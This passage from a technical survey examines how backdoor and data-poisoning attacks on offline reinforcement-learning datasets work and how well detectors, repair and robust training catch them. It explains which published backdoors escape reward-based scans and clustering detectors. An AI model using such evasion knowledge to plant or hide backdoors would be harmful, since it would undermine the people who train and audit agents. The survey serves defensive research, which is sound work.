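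A defender who finds these episodes should remove both groups, because removing only the harmless one activates the backdoor. Filters based on returns are likely to keep both, since the 75th percentile is usually above the average reward. Wang and colleagues did not test a defence, but suggest auditing an agent's behaviour before and after each deletion request.

### What a low-reward scan could see

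The table lists the changes by column. Most entries on consistency with the next state are inferred from the attacks' designs, because the studies did not test this kind of check.

| Attack | Reward | Action | State | Consistency with next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor, Gong and colleagues | One value at the 75th percentile | Harmful | Three speeds at their medians, or a small white square | Trigger and action do not fit |
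| *Universal Black-Box Reward Poisoning Attack* | Higher for poor actions, lower for good ones | Unchanged | Unchanged | Intact |
| Coverage attack, Zhou and colleagues | Unchanged | Small shifts | Small shifts, fewer rare sequences | Slight mismatches |
| TD-error attack, Qiu and colleagues | Not specified | Not specified | Larger shifts where TD errors are large | Probably weaker |
| TD-error backdoor, Zhao and colleagues | Maximum or 75th percentile | Harmful, within the usual range | One feature at its 95th percentile | Trigger and action do not fit |
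| SAPA, He and colleagues | Unchanged | Important actions replaced | Unchanged | Action does not fit |
| UBA-ORL, Wang and colleagues | One value at the 75th percentile | Harmful in one group, original in the other | Six speeds fixed for whole episodes | Speeds do not fit the movement |

A low-reward scan could directly detect only one of these changes, the lowered rewards in the reward-only attack. Those records contain good actions, so deleting them would help the attacker. The scan cannot detect the three backdoors because their tampered records have rewards at or above the 75th percentile.

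The coverage attack and SAPA leave the original rewards in place, so the scan flags a tampered record only if its reward was already below the threshold. A flag is therefore not evidence of tampering. Qiu and colleagues do not specify whether their attack changes the reward column, which determines what the scan would find.

Comparing each record with its next state looks more promising for detecting most of these attacks, although small shifts could be hard to distinguish from sensor noise. It cannot reveal false rewards, so a defender would need to check the reward column separately.

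## Detectors tested on datasets with known tampering

Researchers who plant the tampering themselves know which records they altered, so they can measure a detector's precision and recall directly. Only a few have done this with reinforcement learning data. Their results range from perfect detection to worse than flagging records at random, sometimes for the same detector on the same dataset.

### Detectors that use a trained network

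Two of the detectors that Gong and colleagues tested on BAFFLE, activation clustering and spectral signatures, come from research on backdoors in classifiers. Both need a network already trained on the suspect data. The tester feeds each recorded observation into the network and collects the outputs of its second-to-last layer, called activations. A trigger that changes the network's decision should also change these activations. Neither detector uses the recorded rewards.

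Gong and colleagues applied activation clustering in four steps:

1. Collect the activations for a mixture of tampered and honest observations.
2. Reduce each set of activations to three numbers with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the activations vary most.
3. Divide the records into two groups with k-means, which assigns each record to the nearer of two centres and moves the centres until the groups stop changing.
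4. Flag a group if it contains less than 35% of the records.

K-means always produces two groups, whether or not there is a trigger. Suppose Hopper's leg is in the air in 30% of the records, and this affects the activations more than anything else. The detector then flags the airborne records. If the attacker tampered with 10% of the records, chosen at random, then 10% of the airborne ones are tampered, so the precision is 10%, the same as for random flagging.

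A test in *Stop-and-Go* (2020), a study of backdoors in agents that control traffic congestion, suggests that genuine data can form clear groups. Activation clustering could not distinguish 800 samples containing a trigger from 80,000 genuine ones. The silhouette score, which measures how clearly groups separate and has a maximum of 1, was 0.74 for the genuine data and 0.75 for the poisoned data.

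Spectral signatures give each record a score based on the direction v in which the activations vary most:

score = size of (activations − average activations) · v

The detector flags a fixed number of the highest-scoring records. *PiDAn* (2022) explains that this works if the average activations of tampered and untampered records are far apart compared with the spread within each group.

Detection also depends on the poisoning rate. If a share p of the records is tampered and their average activations are a distance d from the honest average, the tampering adds p(1 − p)d² to the variance along the line between the two averages. Suppose honest activations have a variance of 1 in the trigger's direction and 3 in the direction that reflects the robot's stride. With d = 5 and 10% of the records tampered, the variance in the trigger's direction rises to 3.25, so v points in that direction. With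 1% tampered, it rises only to about 1.25, so v points in the stride's direction and the tampering can no longer be detected from the scores.

Using several directions instead of one can help. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) tested this on models that process program code. More than 10 directions worked well at low poisoning rates, while three or fewer worked better at high rates, so a defender who does not know the poisoning rate cannot tell how many to use. The setting used in earlier studies was not the best in over two-thirds of the attack scenarios.

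### Results on BAFFLE

Gong and colleagues averaged their detection results over five repetitions. The table shows the averages they give across the nine algorithms.

| Detector | Task | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | Hopper | 10.4% | 17.3% | 0.14 |
| Activation clustering | Half-Cheetah | 5.1% | 12.5% | 0.06 |
| Activation clustering | Walker2d | 18.7% | 35.9% | 0.21 |
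| Activation clustering | Driving | 39.4% | 49.5% | 0.42 |
| Spectral signatures | Hopper | 9.3% | 10.6% | 0.10 |
| Spectral signatures | Half-Cheetah | 6.9% | 7.1% | 0.08 |
| Spectral signatures | Walker2d | 19.0% | 30.5% | 0.22 |

If the tested records had the same 10% poisoning rate as the datasets, random flagging would have a precision of 10%. On that assumption, both detectors were close to random on Hopper, worse than random on Half-Cheetah and about twice as precise as random flagging on Walker2d. Flagging every record would give an F1 of 0.18, higher than either detector achieved on Hopper or Half-Cheetah. On the driving task, activation clustering had about four times the precision of random flagging. Spectral signatures did worse, with an average F1 of about 0.26.

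Deleting the records that spectral signatures flagged on Hopper would leave the poisoning rate almost unchanged, at 10.1%.

In the spectral test, Gong and colleagues also let the detector flag up to 1.2 times the true number of tampered records, which a real defender would not know. A defender could instead flag a fixed share of records, such as the 15% of each class used in *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* (2024). In a dataset of 1,000,000 records with 10,000 tampered, flagging 15% would give a precision of at most 6.7%.

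Some of the published figures do not fit these settings. If a detector flags at most 1.2 times the number of tampered records, its precision must be at least its recall divided by 1.2. For the algorithm CQL on Walker2d, spectral signatures had a recall of 62.0%, which requires a precision of at least 51.7%, but the paper gives 24.5%. The separate precisions of activation clustering on Hopper also average about 12%, not the published 10.4%. The averages are a reasonable guide to general performance, but small differences between them mean little.

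### Large differences between algorithms

The results behind the averages vary widely between algorithms. The table gives the precision and recall of activation clustering for five of them. TD3+BC combines value learning with imitation, and AWAC imitates recorded actions more strongly when they have a high estimated advantage.

| Algorithm | Half-Cheetah | Walker2d | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | 0% / 0% | 98.7% / 70.0% | 100% / 100% |
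| IQL | 10.0% / 24.0% | 36.0% / 100% | 89.3% / 100% |
| Imitation | 5.8% / 10.5% | 10.0% / 78.9% | 52.3% / 100% |
| TD3+BC | 0% / 0% | 5.5% / 14.7% | 92.0% / 91.4% |
| AWAC | 0% / 0% | 0.1% / 0.2% | 0% / 0% |

Gong and colleagues suggest that the driving backdoor is easier to detect because its trigger, a white patch, differs sharply from the surrounding pixels. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the patch was the same for all nine algorithms, yet activation clustering found no tampered records for three of them.

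Detection may also depend on how well the agent had learned to drive. Activation clustering caught every tampered record only with CQL, IQL and imitation, which had normal driving returns of at least 400, well above the other six algorithms. But it also caught 91.4% with TD3+BC, which had a return of only 49. On Half-Cheetah, CQL had the highest return of the nine algorithms, and activation clustering caught none of the tampered records. A defender could train several algorithms and compare the flags, but would not know which flags to trust.

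The type of backdoor may contribute to the poor results. In classifiers, both detectors usually examine one class at a time, because a trigger often leads to one wrong class. BAFFLE's harmful action depends on the state, and a robot's action is a list of forces rather than a class, so the tampered records share no single wrong answer. Gong and colleagues give a similar reason for the failure of Neural Cleanse, which tries to reconstruct the trigger from the trained network and identified one for only two of the 36 agents.

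The detectors can also fail on ordinary classifiers. In the *PiDAn* tests, removing the 15% of images with the highest spectral scores eliminated less than half of the poisoned images in a large photo collection and less than 30% in a set of traffic signs. *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* tested defences against several backdoors at once. Among the established methods, spectral signatures did best overall on a set of small photos but failed on traffic signs.

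### Isolation forests and the local outlier factor

Other detectors work directly on the numbers in the records, without a trained policy. An isolation forest picks a random column and a random value, and divides the records into those above and below it. It repeats this within each part until every record is alone. Unusual records tend to need fewer divisions, because few others are near them. The forest averages the number of divisions over many random trees and calculates:

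score = 2^(−average divisions / typical divisions)

In trees built on 256 records, a record typically needs about 10.2 divisions. A record that needs five divisions on average scores 0.71, and one that needs 12 scores 0.44. The detector flags records that score above a chosen threshold.

The local outlier factor compares each record with its nearest neighbours. If a record is on average 0.4 away from its neighbours, and they are only 0.1 away from theirs, its factor is roughly 4. A factor near 1 means the area around the record is about as crowded as the areas around its neighbours, so a record can be far from the centre of the data without appearing unusual.

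Lobo, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Off-Policy Policy Evaluation Methods*, tested both detectors. Off-policy evaluation estimates the value of a policy from data that a different policy collected, for example to judge a treatment policy before trying it on patients. The attack aims to distort this estimate, and in an HIV task, changing 3–5% of the recorded states produced errors of more than 340% in the estimated value of the best policy.

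For the detection tests, Lobo and colleagues altered 5% of the records, each by at most half a standard deviation. The table shows results for the attack on a method that combines estimated action values with reweighted recorded returns. The precision column was calculated from their rates and the 5% poisoning rate.

| Detector | Task | Recall | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
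| Isolation forest | Cancer | 100% | 26% | 17% |
| Isolation forest | HIV | 47% | 16% | 13% |
| Isolation forest | Gridworld | 100% | 90% | 6% |
| Local outlier factor | Cancer | 2% | 5% | 2% |
| Local outlier factor | HIV | 8% | 7% | 6% |
| Local outlier factor | Gridworld | 1% | 7% | 1% |

Flagging records at random would give a precision of 5%. The isolation forest caught every tampered record in Gridworld, a navigation task, but it also flagged 90% of the honest records, so its precision was only slightly better than random. Its flags were more useful on the cancer data, though about five in six were still wrong. The local outlier factor flagged few records, tampered or honest, and in two of the three tasks it flagged tampered records less often than honest ones.

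Lobo and colleagues attribute these results to the limits on their changes. Small changes are hard to find. For example, suppose the values in a single column follow a bell curve and a scan flags anything more than two standard deviations from the average. The scan flags 4.6% of the honest values and 7.3% of the values an attacker has raised by half a standard deviation. If 5% of the values are poisoned, about 8% of the flagged values are poisoned.

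This does not explain how the isolation forest caught every altered record in two tasks. The attack changes the records with the most influence on the estimated value, and these may have been unusual even before the change. If so, they lie in sparse regions of the dataset alongside many unaltered records, and a threshold low enough to catch all the altered records also flags those unaltered ones.

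The results also depend on which evaluation method the attacker targets. When Lobo and colleagues attacked a method that only reweights the recorded rewards, the isolation forest's recall and false positive rate on the HIV data were both 17%, no better than flagging data at random. The local outlier factor did better, with a recall of 32% and a false positive rate of 7%. A defender who does not know which method the attacker is targeting cannot tell which detector will work better.

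### Scoring the middle of a short window

An isolation forest scores each record separately, so it ignores the regular order of real movements. Suppose a robot's recorded positions are 0.2, 0.4, 0.9, 0.8 and 1.0, and that 0.9 is an ordinary value for the dataset as a whole. The 0.9 does not fit between 0.4 and 0.8, but a detector can find this only by comparing neighbouring records.

ADG, the diffusion-based method of Liu and colleagues, scores each step using a window of 2H + 1 consecutive steps centered on it. A diffusion model estimates the noise in the whole window, but the detector uses only the estimate for the middle step. The score is the sum of the squares of that estimate's components. ADG then rescales all the scores to the range from 0 to 1 and flags the records that score above a threshold.

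A detector trained on the suspect dataset may learn to treat corruption as normal. A standard diffusion model learns by adding noise to records and predicting what was added. To avoid learning the corruption, Liu and colleagues train only at noise levels above a chosen minimum. Enough added noise makes corrupted and clean records look similar, so the original corruption has less effect on what the model learns, but too much hides the details that the detector needs.

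They also calculate how strongly corruption should stand out from the model's own errors:

signal-to-noise ratio = ι² × ᾱ / ((1 − ᾱ) × σ²)

Here ι is the size of the corruption, ᾱ measures how much of the original record remains after adding noise, and σ is the typical size of the model's prediction error. The ratio is highest at the lowest noise level used in training, so the detector scores records at that level. Halving ι reduces the ratio to a quarter, which makes small changes much harder to find.

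Liu and colleagues tested the detector on data from a robot kitchen and a robot hand, with noise added to the states. With standard training, the detector found some corrupted records at first but soon missed more of them as it learned the corruption. Training above a minimum noise level greatly reduced the misses. With the best of the three minimum levels they tried, almost all the records that the detector passed as clean were uncorrupted. These results do not count false alarms, so they do not give the detector's precision.

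The final policies, trained after ADG had also repaired the flagged records, improved as the window widened from H = 0 and then levelled off.

These tests do not show that ADG can detect a backdoor. Liu and colleagues corrupted 30% of the records by changing every number in the state by a random amount of up to one standard deviation. For a state with 17 numbers, the squared changes add up to about 5.7 squared standard deviations on average. BAFFLE's trigger changes only three numbers, and its squared changes add up to about 3 if the medians of those numbers are close to their averages. The trigger also repeats the same values in 10% of the dataset, so a model trained on that dataset could learn to treat them as normal. But a window of several steps could reveal that the trigger's speeds do not fit the robot's movement, and only a direct test would show which effect is stronger.

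### Distance from normal states

A simpler way to find unusual combinations of values is the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how the values usually vary together. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Anomaly Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use it to detect abnormal observations in Atari video games. They group the network's activations by the action chosen and calculate the average μ and the covariance matrix Σ for each group. The score of a state with activations f is the smallest value, over all the actions, of:

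(f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)

Suppose there are only two activations, with a correlation of 0.9, and each is one standard deviation from its average. If both are above average, the score is 1.05. If one is above and the other below, the score is 20, because that combination is rare in untampered data. If the activations follow bell curves, a threshold of 5.99 flags about 5% of untampered states for a given action, and would flag only the case that scores 20.

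Tampered records can distort the average and covariance that this score relies on, so Zhang, Sun and colleagues also tested a robust version that calculates both from the most tightly grouped subset of records. It matched or outperformed the standard version when some observations were contaminated.

The contaminated observations contained random noise, changes designed to mislead the agent, or images from other games. None had a false reward, and neither version uses the reward column.

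### OOD-RL-Bench

In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) compared eight detectors on nine kinds of change to the states, actions or movements of a simulated lunar lander. They fitted each detector to 30 clean runs and tested it on 20 altered runs for each kind of change. Scanning a suspect dataset is harder, because a defender may have no clean runs to fit a detector to.

They used the AUROC, the area under the ROC curve, to measure how well the scores ranked altered steps above clean ones. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen altered step scores higher than a randomly chosen clean step, so random scores give 0.5. The table shows the detector with the highest AUROC for seven of the changes. The last column gives its estimated precision at a poisoning rate of 10%, with a threshold that catches 95% of the altered steps.

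| Change | AUROC | False positive rate at 95% recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise in the state | 0.999 | 0% | about 100% |
| Some state readings shuffled over time | 0.999 | 0% | about 100% |
| Delayed observations | 0.697 | 85% | 11% |
| Engine stuck on one action | 0.919 | 51% | 17% |
| All movements enlarged | 0.927 | 17% | 38% |
| Movements gradually enlarged | 0.869 | 49% | 18% |
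| Movements enlarged only when the main engine fires | 0.636 | 88% | 11% |

The detectors found noisy and shuffled states almost perfectly. They were much worse at finding changes to actions and movements, even where the AUROC was high. For the stuck engine, for example, the AUROC was 0.919 but precision was only 17%.

The best detector overall, with an average AUROC of 0.874, predicts the next state from the current state and action. It draws several predictions from each of several networks and uses the smallest error as its score. This method is close to the consistency check that could reveal most of the attacks described earlier. The detector ranked best for delayed observations and all three kinds of enlarged movement, but it needed large changes to work well. Its AUROC was 0.608 when movements were 15% larger than normal and 0.927 when they were 2.2 times as large as normal.

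The stuck engine resembles action tampering because the recorded command may differ from what the lander did. But the detector that found it best measures how unusual the states are, and the stuck engine drives the lander into unusual states. The benchmark does not test data in which someone edited only the action column after a run. Such edits leave the states unchanged, so this detector would have less to detect.

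Mittag and colleagues set the next-state detector's threshold at the highest score it gave to held-out clean data. This kept false alarms low, but on average the first alarm came 272 steps after the change began, out of a possible 334. A detector that ranks records well can therefore still flag very few of them.

The other result is for a detector that measures how quickly similar runs drift apart. Its AUROC was 0.901 when the researchers compared steps after a change with earlier steps. But its scores also rise towards the end of clean runs, and when the researchers instead used clean steps from the same point in a run for comparison, its AUROC fell to 0.539, close to random. Rewards can also rise or fall during a run, so a test of a low-reward scan would also need to compare steps from the same point in a run.

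### The missing test of a low-reward scan

None of the nine changes in *OOD-RL-Bench* alters the recorded reward, although the benchmark's data format includes rewards and researchers can add new changes and detectors. No published study appears to have tested a plain low-reward scan on an offline dataset with known tampering. Such a test would take little extra work in studies like those of Gong and colleagues, who already know which records were tampered with.

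The closest evidence is the plot of reward and cost in *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents*. The poisoned driving runs were much shorter than normal ones, which lowers their total reward even if the reward at each step is ordinary. A scan of total rewards might therefore flag any short run, while a scan of individual steps might find nothing unusual. The plot doesn't show precision or recall for either scan.

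## What removing, down-weighting or repairing data does to the trained policy

A detector is useful only if acting on its flags produces a better policy. A defender can delete the flagged records, reduce their weight in training, or try to restore their original values. Researchers have compared these responses by scoring the resulting policies. Deletion, the usual purpose of a scan, recovered less performance than one might expect, even when the researchers knew exactly which records were wrong.

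### Deleting corrupted records

To test deletion under ideal conditions, Liu and colleagues added noise to 30% of the states in datasets for three simulated robots, then deleted exactly the records they had corrupted. They trained five algorithms on the clean, corrupted and filtered data, using both the full datasets and versions with about 10% of the records.

Deleting data did not fully restore the algorithms' performance, and the shortfall was largest with the small datasets. Deletion worked worst for Decision Transformer and a robust variant of it, because they predict each action from a sequence of earlier steps and deletion leaves gaps in that sequence.

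If a random 30% of states are wrong, deleting every transition that contains one removes about half the dataset, because each transition contains two states and both are correct in only 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of transitions. For a model that reads 20 steps at a time, only 0.7²⁰, or about 0.08%, of the possible sequences contain no wrong state.

The table shows D4RL scores averaged over the three robots. The repaired data comes from ADG, which replaces flagged records instead of deleting them. RIQL and Robust Decision Transformer are variants of IQL and Decision Transformer designed for corrupted data.

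| Algorithm | Full data, corrupted | Full data, repaired | 10% of data, corrupted | 10% of data, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | 37 | 50 | 4 | 7 |
| IQL | 28 | 43 | 10 | 16 |
| RIQL | 23 | 45 | 10 | 11 |
| Decision Transformer | 42 | 58 | 20 | 33 |
| Robust Decision Transformer | 47 | 55 | 23 | 28 |

For CQL, IQL and RIQL, perfect deletion worked about as well as repair overall, so the repaired scores are a rough guide to what perfect deletion achieved. For the two sequence models, repair worked much better than deletion.

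A real detector also misses some corrupted records and flags some clean ones. When Liu and colleagues deleted the records that ADG's detector flagged, the scores of IQL and RIQL did not consistently improve. Deleting more records with a stricter threshold did not help either.

They then removed the corrupted records that the detector had missed. Policies trained on this purified data still did worse than those trained on the repaired data. Since no corrupted records remained, the likely cause is the loss of useful data, including clean records the detector had wrongly flagged. A low-reward scan with many false alarms would cause the same kind of loss.

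### Repairing flagged records

ADG uses one diffusion model to find corrupted steps and another to repair them. The repair has four stages:

1. Train the second model on windows of 11 consecutive steps, each centred on an unflagged step. If the window contains flagged steps, ignore the model's errors on them.
2. Take the window around a flagged step and treat it as a clean window with noise added.
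3. Use the model to estimate the noise and remove it gradually.
4. Replace the flagged step with the middle step of the cleaned window.

In the earlier example with recorded positions of 0.2, 0.4, 0.9, 0.8 and 1.0, a model that had learned the robot's steady movement would shift the 0.9 towards 0.6. The corrected value is only an estimate, and if the robot had actually slipped, the repair would erase a real event.

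The threshold therefore matters for repair too. If it is too low, the model alters honest records, and if it is too high, corrupted records stay in the dataset. On Walker2d data, Liu and colleagues found that a threshold of 0.20 brought the repaired data closest to the original, a comparison that a defender without the original data could not make.

The next table covers 12 datasets: the six used in the deletion test, three from a robot kitchen and three from a robot hand. Each cell shows the average score before and after repair. In the adversarial tests, Liu and colleagues changed the states, and sometimes the actions, to lower the value that a previously trained agent predicted. When they also corrupted rewards, they reversed the signs.

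| Algorithm | Random, states | Random, states, actions and rewards | Adversarial, states | Adversarial, states, actions and rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | 10.6 → 15.4 | 0.9 → 10.2 | 12.2 → 14.0 | 0.8 → 9.5 |
| IQL | 24.9 → 37.4 | 19.0 → 34.0 | 32.2 → 37.9 | 33.6 → 42.0 |
| RIQL | 24.7 → 40.2 | 22.9 → 37.0 | 31.1 → 39.4 | 27.5 → 39.4 |
| Decision Transformer | 45.0 → 58.3 | 32.7 → 41.0 | 46.2 → 60.4 | 47.8 → 54.1 |
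| Robust Decision Transformer | 51.9 → 57.8 | 51.8 → 55.7 | 51.3 → 57.6 | 41.7 → 49.3 |

Repair raised the average score in all 20 comparisons, though not on every dataset. For example, Robust Decision Transformer's score fell from 116.6 to 93.4 on one robot-hand task with adversarial states. The choice of algorithm still mattered. CQL scored close to zero on the robot-hand tasks with or without repair. With random corruption of states, actions and rewards, Decision Transformer scored 41.0 on repaired data, while Robust Decision Transformer scored 51.8 on unrepaired data.

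Some of this corruption would have been easy to find without a diffusion model. In the random tests that included rewards, Liu and colleagues replaced the true rewards with random numbers between −30 and 30. A Half-Cheetah run with a return of 7,000 earns an average of 7 per step. About two-thirds of the false rewards would be below −10 or above 10, so a check of the reward range could catch many of them. A scan for low rewards alone would miss the half of these that are above 10.

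### Robust losses and cautious value estimates

A defender can use a training method that limits the influence of suspicious records instead of deleting or repairing them. RIQL, by Yang and colleagues, modifies IQL to do this. They chose IQL because it had withstood corruption better than most other algorithms. They attribute this mainly to how it imitates recorded actions. Plain imitation lost only 0.4% of its performance under random corruption, but its average score was 23.7, compared with 43.6 for IQL.

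RIQL's most important change is to the loss, the measure of error that training minimises. IQL squares the TD error, so a few extreme errors can dominate training. RIQL uses the Huber loss, where x is the TD error and δ is a chosen limit:

loss = x² / (2δ) if the size of x is at most δ

loss = size of x − δ/2 if it is larger

With the Huber loss, an error larger than δ pulls the prediction no harder than an error of δ. Suppose ten records show the warehouse robot going round from the dock. Nine give a value of 2.8, and a tampered one gives 9.8. Minimising the squared error predicts the average, 3.5, while the Huber loss with δ = 1 predicts about 2.9. But if six of the ten records are tampered, the squared error gives 7.0 and the Huber loss gives 9.1. The Huber loss therefore helps when most of the comparable records are untampered, but can increase the error when most are tampered.

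RIQL also trains several networks to predict each action value and uses one of the lower predictions. For example, five networks might predict 9.8, 9.9, 10.0, 10.1 and 10.2 for an honest record, and 4, 7, 10, 13 and 16 for a corrupted one. Both sets average 10, but the second-lowest prediction is 9.9 for the honest record and 7 for the corrupted one. Under IQL's advantage weighting, with β = 1 and the state's value unchanged, using the second-lowest prediction instead of the average divides the corrupted record's weight by about 20 and reduces the honest record's weight by about 10%.

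The table compares IQL and RIQL when 30% of one part of the data is corrupted. The scores are averages over the same three robots, calculated from Yang and colleagues' results.

| Corrupted part | IQL, random | RIQL, random | IQL, adversarial | RIQL, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | 34 | 39 | 34 | 52 |
| Action | 63 | 73 | 31 | 54 |
| Reward | 59 | 71 | 58 | 65 |
| Next state | 19 | 58 | 9 | 54 |

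Across all tests, RIQL averaged 60.0 under random corruption and 56.2 under adversarial corruption, compared with 43.6 and 33.1 for IQL. It helped most with false next states, which often produce extreme TD errors. The adversarial reward test flipped the signs of true rewards, so many false rewards would have been negative and easy to flag.

RIQL's advantage did not hold in all of ADG's tests. On the unrepaired data, its average score was lower than IQL's for three of the four kinds of corruption.

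### Weights based on uncertainty

*Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* includes UWMSG, a practical version of the uncertainty weighting described earlier. UWMSG trains ten networks to predict action values and divides each record's squared error by the standard deviation of their predictions, or by 1 if that is larger. A record whose predictions have a standard deviation of 5 counts a fifth as much as one whose predictions have a standard deviation of 1 or less.

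*Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* tested UWMSG on three robots, using training data with false rewards or next states. UWMSG had a higher average return than the same algorithm without weights in all 12 tests, and its overall average was 2,212.8 compared with 1,083.6. About two-thirds of the difference came from Half-Cheetah, where returns are larger than on the other robots.

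The theoretical weights do not depend on recorded rewards, but the networks in UWMSG learn from those rewards, so false rewards can change the weights. If many tampered records consistently support the same wrong value, the networks may all learn that value and give those records full weight.

*Uncertainty-based Offline Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning for Robustness under Diverse Data Corruptions* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a related method called TRACER. It predicts a distribution of possible action values rather than a single value, and gives records less influence when the distribution has high entropy, meaning that it is spread widely. It estimates this uncertainty from the relationships among states, actions, rewards and values.

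TRACER clearly outperformed several leading methods, both when corruption affected one part of the data and when it affected several at once. But untampered records of risky actions can also have high entropy, because unpredictable results can produce a wide distribution of values. TRACER may therefore reduce the influence of these records too.

### Prediction errors in sequence models

Robust Decision Transformer, from *Tackling Data Corruption in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Sequence Modeling*, adds three protections to Decision Transformer. Embedding dropout randomly hides parts of the model's internal representation of its inputs, so the model relies less on any single input, which may be false. Gaussian weighted learning gives an action or reward less influence when it differs greatly from the model's prediction. Iterative data correction replaces suspicious actions and rewards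 with the model's predictions as training continues.

This check measures how well a record fits the surrounding sequence, so it can flag an unexpectedly high reward without flagging a low reward that the model predicts. But a model trained on many similar tampered sequences may learn to predict them too.

Without repair, the robust version of Decision Transformer averaged 51.8 in ADG's tests with random corruption of states, actions and rewards, while the ordinary version averaged 32.7. But under adversarial corruption of the same parts, the robust version averaged 41.7 and the ordinary version 47.8. About two-thirds of that shortfall came from a single robot-hand task, in which the robust version scored 4.7 and the ordinary version 54.5.

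### Comparison with clean trajectories

A defender who has some trusted trajectories can give more weight to records that resemble them. *Density-Ratio Weighted Behavioral Cloning* trains a network to distinguish trusted trajectories from those in the suspect dataset. If d is the network's estimated probability that a trajectory came from the trusted set, its weight is:

weight = d / (1 − d), with a minimum of 0.001 and a maximum of 2

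A trajectory with d = 0.1 gets a weight of about 0.11, and one with d = 0.5 gets a weight of 1. With d = 0.9 the formula gives 9, which the method reduces to 2. The policy then imitates the suspect trajectories according to these weights. The trusted trajectories affect the policy only through the weights.

The study tested noise in states and actions, shuffled next states, and positive rewards with their signs reversed. The method kept more than 80% of its clean-data performance with up to 60% of the trajectories corrupted. Ordinary imitation lost performance roughly in proportion to the corruption, leaving about 52% when 60% of the trajectories were corrupted. The comparison required a trusted set containing 20% of the expert trajectories, which may be far more than a defender has.

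One result is hard to explain. With noise in the actions of every training trajectory, the weighted method still had a return above 10,000 on Half-Cheetah, compared with about 2,500 for ordinary imitation. Weighting alone should not produce such a large difference, because there were no clean trajectories to weight more heavily. Weighting better explains the results at lower corruption levels.

*dataRLsec* (Pandian and Kshetri, 2026) adds a check of the trusted file's hash, a short code calculated from its contents. If someone changes the file after the defender has saved the hash, the new hash won't match the saved one. But if no saved hash exists, the procedure calculates one from the current file, so it would accept an already altered file. Pandian and Kshetri give no performance scores for the combined method, and they warn that trusted data may be unavailable and that the weights may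 not detect carefully modelled attacks.

### Training without looking for bad records

Some methods try to make training less sensitive to corruption without deciding which records are suspicious. Xu and Chen (2025), in *Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, suggest that corrupted data can lead training to a sharp minimum, a set of network weights whose error is low but rises steeply if the weights change slightly.

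Sharpness-aware minimisation looks for network weights whose error stays low when the weights change slightly. Each training step first moves the weights a short distance in the direction that increases the error fastest. It then calculates the change that would reduce the error at that point and applies it to the original weights. Xu and Chen use this method only for the network that estimates state values, because that gave the best results in a preliminary test. Every record stays in the dataset and counts as much as usual in training.

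They corrupted 30% of the data for three robots, changing only states in some tests and a mixture of states, actions and rewards in others. The table shows the average scores.

| Algorithm and corruption | Ordinary training | Sharpness-aware training |
|---|---|---|
| IQL, random | 34.5 | 44.4 |
| IQL, adversarial | 22.5 | 36.0 |
| RIQL, random | 34.0 | 39.5 |
| RIQL, adversarial | 38.2 | 40.1 |

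Results varied widely around the averages. Nearly half of IQL's gain under adversarial corruption came from one test on Hopper, where its score rose from 16 to 55 with a standard deviation of 28. RIQL did worse with sharpness-aware training in 4 of its 12 tests. Each result came from only three training runs, and the step size differed between robots and kinds of corruption. A defender with only the dataset could not choose a step size by testing the resulting policies.

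### Unlearning known bad trajectories

If a defender finds tampered trajectories after training, retraining without them can take a lot of time and computation. *TRAJDELETER* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a faster way to remove their influence from an existing agent. The method first lowers the agent's predicted action values on the unwanted trajectories while keeping them high on the others. It then continues training to bring the agent's values on the remaining trajectories close to those of the original agent.

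After unlearning 1% of the data, Hopper returns averaged 1,297 points lower without this second stage than with it. The whole procedure takes about 1.5% of the time needed to retrain from scratch.

To test recovery from poisoning, the researchers set the actions in 1% or 5% of the trajectories to 1.5 times their mean value. They then gave the method the exact list of trajectories to forget. The table shows returns averaged over six offline algorithms.

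| Robot | Trained on clean data | 1% poisoned | 1% unlearned | 5% poisoned | 5% unlearned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,357 | 2,169 | 3,299 | 2,059 | 3,421 |
| Half-Cheetah | 5,761 | 5,263 | 6,029 | 5,455 | 5,679 |
| Walker2d | 3,868 | 3,127 | 3,949 | 3,158 | 3,855 |

Unlearning brought returns back to roughly the level of agents trained on clean data. The test shows only how to repair an agent once someone has found the bad trajectories.

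Most of the damage could remain if a scan misses some of the poisoned trajectories. On Hopper, poisoning 5% of the trajectories lowered returns by 38.6%, and poisoning only 1% lowered them by 35.4%. If a scan found four-fifths of the poisoned trajectories and left about 1% in the dataset, the agent might recover very little. Gong, Li and colleagues did not test this case.

False alarms can also make the policy worse. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 trajectories, 50 of them tampered, and a scan has 60% recall and 10% precision. The scan would miss 20 tampered trajectories, and the method would forget the 300 it flagged, 270 of them untampered. If a low-reward scan flagged the warehouse robot's climb up the ramp, lowering the climb's predicted value would discourage the robot from taking the better route.

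### Policies with backdoors

Most of these experiments use random noise, reversed rewards, or changes that lower an action's estimated value. They measure how well the policy performs in a clean environment. A backdoored agent may already perform well there, so a better score after cleaning would be weak evidence that the backdoor was gone.

The signals used to down-weight noisy records may also miss backdoor records that are consistent with one another. The Huber loss reduces the influence of false records only when clean records contradict them, but the clean data may contain no examples with the trigger. Networks trained on thousands of similar tampered records may estimate similar values for them, leaving little uncertainty to detect. Weighting whole trajectories has the same weakness as scanning by return when the tampered steps are spread throughout the dataset.

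Repairing only part of a tampered record could do more harm than leaving it alone. Suppose a backdoor record combines false speed readings with a harmful action and a raised reward. If a method restores only the speeds, the agent learns from the record to take the harmful action in an ordinary state, without the trigger. To find out whether a repair works, researchers would need to measure returns with and without the trigger, before and after cleaning the data.

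## Checks that use information from outside the dataset

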